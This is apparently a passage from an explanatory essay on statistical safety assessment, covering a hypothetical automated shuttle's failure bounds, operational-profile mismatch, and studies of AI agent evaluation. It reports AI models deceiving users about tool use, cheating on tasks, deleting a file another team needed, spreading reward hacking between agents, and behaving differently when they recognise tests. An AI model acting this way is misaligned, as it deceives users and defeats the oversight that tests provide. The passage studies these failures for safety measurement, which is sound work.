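The effect of a mismatch is easy to calculate if the most dangerous queries are all more common in real use than in testing by the same factor. If that factor is ten, 10,000 real queries contain as many of them as 100,000 test queries, so the forecast in the example should be 0.021 instead of 0.0056. As in the worst-case bound for the shuttle, the result depends on the ratio of the real share to the test share, but here the ratio is for queries that are too rare to appear in a small sample.

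### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take test prompts from its users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, deletes the last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about the use of a tool. The rate of misbehaviour in the sample is the forecast for the new model, and the same check on real traffic after release shows how accurate the forecast was.

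The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For 13 of these changes, the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that previously caused misbehaviour. The replays got the direction right in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

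The evidence is weaker for the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better overall. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much, and selecting them afterwards puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

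The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. A shortage of prompts can't explain a gap this large, because 100,000 turns at the actual rate would contain about 35 cases.

The error of any test result can be divided into two parts. Write θᵢ for the failure rate in condition i during testing and θᵢ* for the rate in the same condition in real use. The real overall rate minus the test result is then

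the sum of (pᵢ − wᵢ)θᵢ + the sum of pᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)

The first part comes from the wrong mix of conditions, and the second from a system that behaves differently during tests. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying conversations from after the release, so the prompts had the right mix. Without the difference between replay and real use, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause of this difference was a technical discrepancy in how they generated the answers, which they have since corrected.

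The small effect of the mix is encouraging, but it applies to successive versions of one product over a few months. The researchers warn that it doesn't show what would happen if a new model could do much more than the old one. Users would then make requests that don't appear in any earlier log. The sample also excludes business customers, programmers who use the model through its API, and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more over time within a release than from one release to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this.

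Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. OpenAI notes that the chats people agreed to share may not be representative of more sensitive uses.

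Replays can't reliably find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favours riskier conversations.

OpenAI has continued to use replays for newer models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which caused about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison uses OpenAI's own mix of work, and a hospital or a bank would give the models different tasks.

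### A ranking based on 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to rank 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the average of its cheating rates in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a large file that another team is using.

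| Model | Average cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios with constant cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Averaging gives each scenario a weight of 4%, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a company's tasks have a very different mix of scenarios.

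The averages alone are enough to test how far some of the ranking depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose no scenario is more than twice as common in a company's work as in the test, which means none exceeds 8% of the work. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate can then at most double, to 1.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided cheating 37.2% of the time, and that rate can at most double to 74.4%, so it would still cheat at least 25.6% of the time. The order of these two models cannot change until some scenario is about 2.6 times as common as in the test, which would make it more than 10% of the work.

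Models with similar averages can switch ranks much more easily. For example, one model might always cheat in one scenario and never in the others, for an average of 4%. Another might cheat half the time in four other scenarios, for an average of 8%. If the first scenario makes up 20% of a company's tasks and those four make up 5% in total, the first model would cheat on 20% of tasks and the second on 2.5%, so the model with the lower average would cheat eight times as often.

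To find out whether this happens, an analyst needs each model's cheating rate in each scenario, the number of runs behind it, and the share of a company's tasks that resemble each scenario. Faisal reports that Gray Swan groups the scenarios into 11 environments and publishes each model's results for each environment. Reweighting by environment would be a useful start, though it would miss differences between scenarios in the same environment. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for a company to match them to its own tasks. Other benchmarks are more open. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) released all the tasks and the complete record of what each agent did.

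The company would have to collect the task shares itself. With 11 environments, it would need about 2,100 logged tasks for the Weissman bound to show, with 95% confidence, that the logged shares are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of its true profile. With 25 scenarios, it would need about 4,100.

### Instructions and teammates as operating conditions

A description of how people use an agent needs to cover the wording of their instructions as well as their tasks, because wording can change how often the agent cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating and 8.5% when they listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. If half of a company's users gave the strict instructions and the other half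 didn't mention cheating, the rate would be about 21%. Four of the 22 models cheated more when told not to.

When agents work in teams, their teammates' behaviour is a further operating condition, which tests of single agents leave out. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At these rates, about 6% of a company's agents would cheat if a tenth of them had a cheating neighbour, and 23% would if half of them did.

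This breaks the weighted sum's assumption that failures don't change the operational profile. The shuttle's failures don't affect how often it rains, so its developer can estimate the profile separately from the failure probabilities. But each agent that cheats increases the number of agents with a cheating neighbour, which changes the profile. A log from a team of honest agents would therefore understate how often a less honest model encounters a cheating neighbour. Rejecting the cheats may not stop them from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

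### When a model recognizes a test

Reweighting corrects the first part of the error formula, the difference in the mix, but not the second, which arises when the same model behaves differently on the same task because it believes someone is testing it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

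Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, mainly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one while working. References to being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 26.8% of tests for scheming and 1.2% of tests for cheating. The actual recognition rates could be higher because written reasoning may be incomplete.

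Test recognition can greatly weaken a safety claim. Suppose a model passes 2,000 tests, which gives a standard 95% upper bound of 0.0015 on its failure rate. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, so only the unrecognized tests are informative. If it recognized 26.8% of the tests, about 1,460 would remain and the bound would be 0.002. If it recognized 98.9%, only 22 would remain and the bound would be 0.14. A tester who doesn't know how often the model recognizes tests and how it responds can't tell which bound applies.

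Replayed conversations reduce this problem because real users wrote the prompts. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations. This similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that a model couldn't tell the two apart.

Williams and colleagues directly compared real and simulated coding-agent sessions. Realistic replays are harder to make for these agents because they read files and run programs. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so another model imitates the responses of its tools. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic imitation, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database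 of past tool responses and read-only network access.

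## What the intervals leave out

The shuttle's intervals all depend on one log of 200 trips and one list of four conditions. They are too narrow if something important never happened during those trips, if the trips were not independent, or if next year's passengers travel at different times. A developer can allow for some of these errors by widening the interval, because the log or an outside record limits how large those errors can be. Other errors shift the whole interval by an unknown amount, and only new observations can reveal them.

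*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, cites Lu and colleagues' survey of risk-assessment methods for autonomous driving. Many of these methods still work poorly when operational profiles change or when scenarios are rare or unknown.

### Conditions missing from the log

It never snowed during the shuttle's 200 trips. If snow falls on a share p of trips, the chance of seeing none in 200 trips is (1 − p)^200, the same formula as for a test record with no failures. The 95% upper limit on the share of snowy trips is therefore about 3/200, or 0.015. A shuttle that always failed in snow could have a failure probability of 0.015 from snow alone, six times its target of 0.0025. To lower the limit to that target, the developer would need about 1,200 trips without snow, or reliable weather records.

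This limit applies to a single condition that the developer named in advance. For a list of M conditions, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limit ln(M/α)/n, which applies at once to all the listed conditions missing from the log. For the shuttle, with ten named conditions, this limit is 0.026. M has to include the conditions that did occur. A developer who counts only the missing ones after reading the log will get a limit that is too low.

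Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use similar reasoning to decide when to stop collecting driving data. They add an imaginary undiscovered type of scenario to the known types, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. For a highway with 15 known types and a new one that makes up 0.1% of scenarios, a developer needs 2,991 recorded scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing all 16. The simple formula gives nearly the same number, 3/0.001 = 3,000.

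For a city with 30 known types, some as rare as one scenario in 10,000, the requirement rises to 46,007 scenarios. Most of those are needed only for the rare known types to appear again. The developer has already seen those types, so 3,000 scenarios are still enough to look for the new one. The calculation also allows for only one undiscovered type. If there could be 100 types in all, the formula for a list requires about 7,600 scenarios.

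Neither formula estimates how often conditions that nobody has listed will occur. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to do this, which Good published in 1953:

share of future use in unseen conditions ≈ (number of conditions seen exactly once)/n

A condition with share p is missing from the log with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected unseen share. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this probability by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the condition's contribution to the expected unseen share.

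Suppose the shuttle's staff also record roadworks, blocked stops and street events for each trip, and six kinds of trip then occur only once. The estimated share of trips in unseen conditions is 6/200, or 0.03. A shuttle that never failed in familiar conditions would still miss its target if it failed on more than one in 12 of the unfamiliar trips.

The estimate is rough for a short log. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n, which for 200 trips means a typical error of up to about 0.055. The estimate can also be falsely reassuring. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample may happen to contain nothing that occurred only once, which suggests complete coverage. The shuttle's original log has this problem. Its four conditions occur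 120, 50, 26 and 4 times, so the estimate is zero.

Colombi and colleagues add that an estimate of the total unseen share cannot distinguish one fairly common condition from many extremely rare ones. An unseen share of 3% could be a single condition that the developer will soon meet and can then test, or 300 conditions that each occur on one trip in 10,000. The second case is a serious possibility because, according to *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, unusual driving situations probably follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare events together make up a substantial share.

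All of this requires someone to notice that a condition is new. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that a method based on predefined tags cannot detect scenarios that the tags do not describe. Staff can instead record anything that surprises them. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, since a low rate suggests they will stay rare in the near future, provided that someone is actually looking for them.

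### How finely to divide the conditions

The number of conditions seen once depends on how finely the developer divides them. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) study the share of real use that falls in conditions with fewer than a chosen number of observations. One of their data sets contains 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gives 14 conditions. Adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The share of use in poorly covered conditions rises at each step. With a still finer division of sensor data, about 95% of use falls in conditions with fewer than five observations.

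A figure like 95% depends as much on the categories as on the data. If the categories are fine enough, every observation is unique and the poorly covered share is 100%. The published figures also leave out conditions that never occurred in the data. Pal and colleagues present their method as an application of Good and Turing's, but they calculate the results from observed shares, which are zero for unseen conditions.

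Coarse categories cause the opposite error. Merging conditions can only make coverage look better, so the poorly covered share is at least as large as a coarse list shows. For example, the shuttle's 40 wet-night tests might include no downpours, even though they seem to cover wet nights. When a scenario leaves out factors that affect the risk, Werling and colleagues advise using conservative estimates or dividing the scenario into smaller ones.

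A developer can check whether the result depends on how finely the operating conditions are divided by repeating the calculation with a coarser list and a finer one. Giving each condition its own prior can raise the failure estimate even when the evidence is the same, so the comparison should use confidence bounds or keep the total weight of the priors fixed. If the result changes a lot, the developer can report the range, or divide only the conditions where the danger plausibly varies. For example, it makes sense to divide wet nights by the amount of rain, but probably not by day of the week. The developer should choose the divisions before seeing the test results, to avoid picking the list that gives the most favorable result.

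### Trips and tests that are not independent

Rain often lasts for hours, so if one evening trip is wet, the next one probably is too. The shuttle's four wet-night trips may all have taken place on the same evening. When observations come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an estimated share is larger than for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

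design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is an observation's own variance, and each of the other m − 1 observations in its group adds ρ. If the 200 trips came from ten days, with 20 trips a day and a correlation of 0.2 between trips on the same day, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The log then provides about as much information as 200/4.8, or about 42, independent trips.

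Counting the log as 42 trips more than doubles the width of most intervals. The Weissman bound on the distance between the log and the profile rises from 0.12 to 0.26. With the same 2% of trips on wet nights, the upper Clopper-Pearson limit for the wet-night share rises from 0.050 to about 0.12. For a condition that lasts all day, such as heavy snow, the log counts as only ten observations, and the upper limit on the condition's share is 0.26 instead of 0.015.

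More trips on the same days would help very little. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of trips on ten days gives no more information than 10/0.2 = 50 independent trips. The same 200 trips spread over 100 days would be equivalent to 167 independent trips.

The developer can estimate the design effect by dividing the observed variance of the daily shares by the variance expected if trips were independent. A simpler correction is to bootstrap whole days instead of single trips, which keeps trips from the same day together. Both methods are rough with only ten days of data.

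Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *When the Score Becomes the Target* how much this can matter in driving benchmarks. They compared several driving models before and after the models' developers optimized them for a benchmark score. They calculated a 95% interval for each change twice, once by resampling individual scenes and once by resampling whole driving logs, each of which can contain many related scenes.

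| Model and measure | Change, resampling scenes | Change, resampling driving logs |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B, overall score | 0.038 to 0.046 | 0.035 to 0.050 |
| ReCogDrive-2B, unsteadiness of planned heading | 1.15 to 1.23 | 1.07 to 1.31 |
| Qwen-Drive, driving in the correct direction | −0.002 to just below 0 | −0.003 to 0 |
| TOAD, overall score | Just above 0 to 0.002 | Just below 0 to 0.002 |
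| NoRD, distance from the planned path | −0.007 to 0.013 | −0.013 to 0.019 |

Qwen-Drive's small decline in driving in the correct direction and TOAD's small gain in score became uncertain when Zhu and colleagues resampled by log. The change for NoRD and a change in heading for GTRS-Dense were already uncertain when they resampled by scene. ReCogDrive-2B's changes were large enough to remain clear, although its interval for heading became three times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine.

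Test results can also depend on one another. Salako and Zhao use a model in which λ is the probability that one failure is followed by another. Suppose the shuttle's true failure probability is exactly 0.0025.

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing all 2,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 (independent tests) | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 60% |

When failures are rare, n passes in this model provide about as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent passes. If λ is 0.5, the shuttle's 95% bound doubles from 0.0015 to 0.003, which is above the target. If no test has failed, the developer can't estimate λ, because there are no failures to check for clustering. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume independence when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. A tester can approximate these conditions by restarting the system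 before each test and drawing the scenarios at random.

### More data from the wrong trips

To estimate how often each scenario occurs, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) assume that the data come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Hauer and colleagues give the counterexample of a developer who records highway driving only on one straight ten-kilometre stretch. The shuttle's staff might have cancelled trips in bad weather or recorded the log mostly in summer.

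Suppose wet nights will make up 4% of trips in service, but only 2% of the kind of trips that the developer logs.

| Logged trips | Wet nights | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Contains the true 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.005 to 0.050 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0.014 to 0.027 | No |
| 20,000 | 400 | 0.018 to 0.022 | No |

Adding trips narrows the interval around 2% rather than the true value, because every added trip has the same bias. The short log gives a better interval only because it happens to be wide enough to include the true value.

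The developer can't detect the bias from the log alone and has to compare the log with other information, such as weather records, the planned timetable or a list of cancelled trips. If the log contains some trips of every kind, reweighting can correct the bias. For example, the shuttle's log might contain 150 trips from the summer half of the year, one of them on a wet night, and 50 from the winter half, three of them on wet nights. If the service will run equally often in both halves, the estimated wet-night share is ½ × 1/150 + ½ × 3/50, or 0.033 instead of 0.02. The interval also becomes wider, because the 50 winter trips now have half the weight.

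Weights can't replace trips that are missing altogether. If the log contains no winter trips, the developer needs to collect some or use outside records to estimate the winter shares. An arbitrary margin, such as doubling the interval, is safe only if someone can show that the bias is smaller than the margin.

### Use that changes over time

Even an unbiased log goes out of date. If a new stop beside a stadium brought more evening passengers, the old trips would no longer be representative of the service. Discarding them leaves too little data, but keeping them all makes the estimate slow to reflect the change.

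Pietrantuono and colleagues choose how much history to keep by running several estimates in parallel:

1. Divide the requests into batches in the order in which they arrived.
2. Estimate the profile from several lengths of history, such as the latest batch only, the last five batches and the whole log. Each estimate is a Dirichlet distribution.
3. Calculate how probable the requests in the latest batch are under each estimate.
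4. Use the estimate that gives them the highest probability, and repeat the comparison when the next batch arrives.

In an invented example, a service receives five kinds of request equally often, in batches of 40. After 800 requests (20 batches), the shares change to 10%, 5%, 30%, 25% and 30%. Before the change, neither using the full history nor using only the latest batch is consistently better. Afterwards, using only the latest batch is clearly better until about batch 150, when the two methods again perform similarly. The advantage of ignoring the history is much greater with a larger change, where one kind of request rises to 60% and another falls to 1%.

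The method may keep discarding history for too long. In the steps the paper describes, each estimate already includes the latest batch when the estimates are compared on that batch, which favours the one with the shortest history. By a rough calculation, the full history would start to predict new requests better a few dozen batches after the smaller change, long before batch 150. A developer can avoid this problem by scoring each estimate on a new batch before adding that batch to it.

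The researchers also tested the method on their five text-processing web services, sending each 2,500 requests under one profile and then 2,500 under another. With the selected history instead of the full history, the average error in the failure probability fell from 0.0285 to 0.0049 after a moderate change and from 0.054 to 0.0185 after a large one. The improvement was uneven, and after the large change the estimate for the language-detection service was 0.094 when the true value was 0.029. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

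Changes in rare conditions take much longer to detect. If the shuttle's share of wet-night trips doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number in 40 trips would rise only from 0.8 to 1.6. The developer may learn of such a change sooner from a new timetable or a weather forecast than from the log. The developer cannot predict future changes from the log alone, however long it is, but if they know what is planned, they can calculate the failure probability for a range of future profiles.

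### The same condition, a different failure probability

Reweighting cannot correct for a failure probability that changes within a condition. Suppose the shuttle fails on one in 1,000 wet nights with drizzle and one in 20 with a downpour. If a tenth of wet nights have downpours, the failure probability on wet nights is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059. If half do, it is 0.0255, more than four times as high, even if wet nights are no more common.

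In this case the developer can divide wet nights into drizzle and downpours, then estimate the share and failure probability of each. This won't help if the system behaves differently in identical conditions. Zhu and colleagues found a clear example when they ran driving models on the same 288 difficult scenes with two methods of simulating the vehicle's movement. One method used a controller to steer the vehicle along the planned path, while the other placed the vehicle at exactly the planned positions. The table shows how often Qwen-Drive left the road before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.

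| How the simulator carries out the plan | Departures before training | Departures after training |
|---|---|---|
| A controller follows the plan | 66 | 27 |
| The vehicle moves exactly as planned | 26 | 111 |

Training more than halved the number of road departures with one method and more than quadrupled it with the other. Both methods used the same scenes, so the total variation distance between the two sets was zero and no reweighting was needed. A developer who used only the first method would have reported that 9% of runs left the road, while the second method gave 39%. Two other models, NoRD and TOAD, improved their overall scores with both methods, so the problem does not affect every system.

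The failure rate measured in testing can differ from the real one even under the same conditions, and the intervals don't account for this. The difference can arise when a language model behaves better because it recognizes a test, or when the software is updated after testing. To check, a developer can run some of the same scenarios in both the test setup and the real one and compare the failure rates for each condition. If the rates differ, the developer needs new tests in the real setup, unless independent evidence puts a limit on the difference.

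### When to widen the interval and when to collect evidence

A wider interval is justified when the developer can calculate or defend a limit on the error. For most of the problems above, only part of the error has such a limit.

| Source of error | What a wider interval can cover | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | The largest plausible share of a named condition | Whether the system is safe in that condition |
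| Choice of categories | Differences between several reasonable lists | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Dependent trips | The loss of information, if the log covers enough days | The strength of the correlation, if it covers only a few |
| Biased log | The uncertainty that remains after reweighting | Seasons, places or users missing from the log |
| Changing use | A stated range of future profiles | Changes outside that range |
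| Changing failure probability | A change with a known limit | A change of unknown size |

ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when a vehicle's components work as designed, requires both calculation and new evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. The standard recommends exploring real-world scenarios and running long fleet tests, and it requires monitoring after release. Its example calculation of the necessary driving distance assumes that hazardous events are independent and occur at a constant rate. The distance can therefore be too short if trips are correlated or use changes over time.

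Fleet tests are expensive, and Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals to reduce them. Several were promising, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

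## How intervals change a safety decision

Nobody can test the shuttle indefinitely, so at some point someone has to decide whether it may carry passengers. A single estimate of the failure probability is either below the target or above it. An interval can also include the target, so it leads to one of three decisions:

- Accept the system if the whole interval meets the target.
- Reject it if the whole interval misses the target.
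- Otherwise, withhold judgement until more evidence or a narrower use settles the question.

The table applies this rule to 2,000 tests and the shuttle's target of 0.0025, assuming for now that the test mix matches real use. Each limit has 95% confidence.

| Failures in 2,000 tests | Lower limit | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0015 | Accept |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0024 | Accept |
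| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0031 | Withhold |
| 9 | 0.0023 | 0.0078 | Withhold |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0085 | Reject |

Rejecting the shuttle and withholding judgement both keep it out of service. After a rejection, the developer has to improve the shuttle, but after a withheld judgement, the developer may only need to learn more about it.

An interval that includes the target is not evidence of danger, because its width depends largely on how much data the developer collected. Even a shuttle that could never fail would get the same interval as any other shuttle with the same failure-free record. The lower limit for a failure-free record is always zero, so such a record can justify accepting the shuttle or withholding judgement, but never rejecting it.

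### Comparing two systems

Overlapping intervals do not show that two systems are equally safe. Suppose shuttle A fails on 4% of wet nights and 0.05% of other trips, while shuttle B fails on 5% of wet nights and 0.1% of other trips. If wet nights make up between 0.5% and 5% of trips, A's failure probability is between 0.0007 and 0.0025, and B's is between 0.0012 and 0.0035. The intervals overlap, yet A is safer overall for any share of wet nights, because it fails less often both on wet nights and on other trips.

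The overlap comes from comparing A in a rainy year with B in a dry one. Both would run on the same route, so the developer should calculate the difference in failure probability under each possible profile. B's is always higher, by 0.00055 to 0.00098.

Sometimes which system is safer depends on the profile. A shuttle that fails on 5% of trips on wet nights and never otherwise is safer than one that fails on 0.1% of all trips, but only if fewer than 2% of trips are on wet nights. The shuttle's log isn't enough to determine whether this is the case.

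Two 95% intervals for sampling error can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the estimates are independent and equally precise, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant, but the intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9 standard errors.

### Three remedies for an undecided shuttle

The standard bound of 0.0015 meets the shuttle's target. But the log is consistent with a wet-night share of up to 0.050, which raises the worst-case bound to 0.0037 at 92.5% joint confidence. The decision therefore changes from accepting the shuttle to withholding judgement, even though the shuttle passed every test.

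The developer can run more tests on wet nights, log more trips, or stop running the shuttle on wet nights.

| Remedy | Highest plausible wet-night share | Wet-night tests | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 40 | 0.0037 |
| 20 more wet-night tests, all passed | 0.050 | 60 | 0.0025 |
| 800 more logged trips, 16 of them on wet nights | 0.031 | 40 | 0.0023 |
| No service on wet nights | 0 | 40 | 0.0022 |

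The 20 tests are barely enough, with an exact bound of 0.00245. The developer would need at least 33 tests to raise the joint confidence to 95%. The calculation also relies on the logged trips being independent. If the trips came from only ten days, the wet-night share could be as high as 0.12, and the shuttle would need about 140 wet-night tests in total.

Bishop and Povyakalo give a rule for planning extra tests. If a condition's share could be Δp higher than expected, running N × Δp extra tests in that condition keeps the original bound valid, where N is the original number of tests. For the shuttle's wet nights, this is 2,000 × 0.03, or 60 extra tests. Twenty extra tests are enough to meet the target because the original bound was well below it.

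Extra tests also protect better against changes in use than a longer log does. With 60 wet-night tests, the shuttle meets its target as long as wet nights make up no more than 5.1% of trips. With 40 tests and the longer log, the limit is 3.5%, which a rainy winter might exceed.

Without wet nights, wet days become the worst case. They could make up as much as 19% of the remaining trips, which gives the bound of 0.0022. Instead of cancelling all wet-night trips, the operator could limit them to one trip in 30. The shuttle would then meet its target with the existing 40 tests, because the operator would control the wet-night share rather than estimate it.

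A restriction works only if the shuttle can detect the conditions it must avoid. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires them to detect conditions such as rain and time of day, anticipate leaving their design domain, and stop safely when they reach its limits. Restrictions can also add risk, since people who can't take the shuttle on a wet night may travel in a more dangerous way.

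A reasonable decision is to accept the shuttle for every condition except wet nights, and to add wet nights once it has passed the 20 extra tests. Meanwhile, the operator should record the trips people request on wet nights, because otherwise the log would contain none and understate future demand.

### Finding out which data to buy

Before paying for more data, the developer can calculate what each purchase could achieve:

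1. Recalculate the bound as if the log were unlimited. With the wet-night share known to be exactly 2%, the shuttle's bound would be 0.0015.
2. Recalculate it as if the tests in the worst condition were unlimited. Wet nights would then add nothing, and wet days would give a bound of about 0.0021.
3. Rule out any purchase that would leave the bound above the target even with unlimited data.
4. For the others, estimate the chance that a realistic amount of data would change the decision, and compare it with the cost.

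Either more wet-night tests or more logged trips could settle the safety decision for the shuttle, but each added test would lower the bound more, on average, than each added trip. Doubling the tests to 80 would reduce the bound to about 0.0021, while doubling the log to 400 trips would reduce it only to about 0.0029 if wet nights still made up 2% of trips.

Neither purchase is certain to work. If the true wet-night share is 2%, there is about an 80% chance that 800 more trips would contain few enough wet nights to meet the target. The shuttle has an 82% chance of passing all 20 additional tests if it fails on one wet night in 100, and a 98% chance if it fails on one in 1,000. A failed test would also be useful, because it would reveal a fault. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers in the nuclear industry then have to correct the software and repeat the tests from the beginning.

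Testing components separately can reduce the data needed. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, respectively. If these misses are independent, the car's estimated failure probability is about 0.000011. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

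However, 1,000 encounters can't establish that the misses are independent, and heavy rain could cause two sensors to miss the same pedestrian. Even if that never happened in the 1,000 encounters, the standard 95% upper bound on its rate would be 0.3%, about 270 times the estimated failure probability.

### The middle or the worst end of the interval

The rule for accepting a system uses the worst end of the interval. Deciding by a central estimate instead would require a prior. The midpoint of the interval, about 0.0018 for 0 to 0.0037, would be a poor choice because nothing in the calculation makes it more likely than any other value. The shuttle's expected failure probability was 0.0021 with a uniform prior for each condition and 0.0005 with a single prior divided among them, and both values meet the target.

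There are good reasons to base the decision on the worst end of the interval. Passengers and pedestrians bear the risk, while the developer decides how much evidence to collect. If the worst end has to meet the target, a developer with little evidence has a reason to collect more. A wrong decision can also cause widespread harm, because every vehicle in a fleet may run the same faulty software.

The main objection to caution is that it can delay a system that would save lives. Suppose the shuttle would replace a minibus that has a failure probability of 0.0030 per trip on the same route, and that their failures are equally harmful. At 20 trips a day, logging 800 more trips on the minibus would take 40 days. If the shuttle's true failure probability is 0.0005, the delay causes two additional failures on average. If it is 0.0037, the delay prevents about 0.6 failures on average.

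Strict tests also reject many safe systems. A shuttle twice as safe as required would have only a 22% chance of completing the roughly 1,200 tests the target requires without a failure. This can happen because the confidence level limits only how often unsafe systems pass.

The choice should therefore depend on how hard it would be to gather more evidence and how easily the operator could reverse the decision. For the shuttle, 20 tests might take a few days, so requiring the worst end of the interval to be acceptable would cause little delay. If the evidence would take years, a central estimate can justify a small trial with close monitoring, provided that the worst end would still be tolerable for the number of trips in the trial. A large fleet needs stronger evidence because it could do much more harm before anyone noticed a problem.

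### How to get the answer you want

A developer can turn the shuttle's undecided result into an acceptance without a single new test or trip.

| Change to the calculation | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0037 | Withhold |
| Combine wet days and wet nights into one condition | 0.0021 | Accept |
| Add a prior worth 200 trips, 1% of them on wet nights | 0.0022 | Accept |
| Reduce the confidence level for the tests from 95% to 80% | 0.0020 | Accept |

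Each change might be defensible if the developer had chosen it beforehand for a good reason. But a developer who tries several and reports only the most favourable result will accept unsafe systems more often than the stated confidence suggests. Priors are especially open to this kind of selection. According to Betschinske and colleagues, there is no standard method for turning expert knowledge into a prior, and even a small software change can make experience with an earlier system unrepresentative. They recommend a flat prior until such a method exists. But several flat priors can together imply a strong belief about the whole system, as in the shuttle example, so the developer still has to check them.

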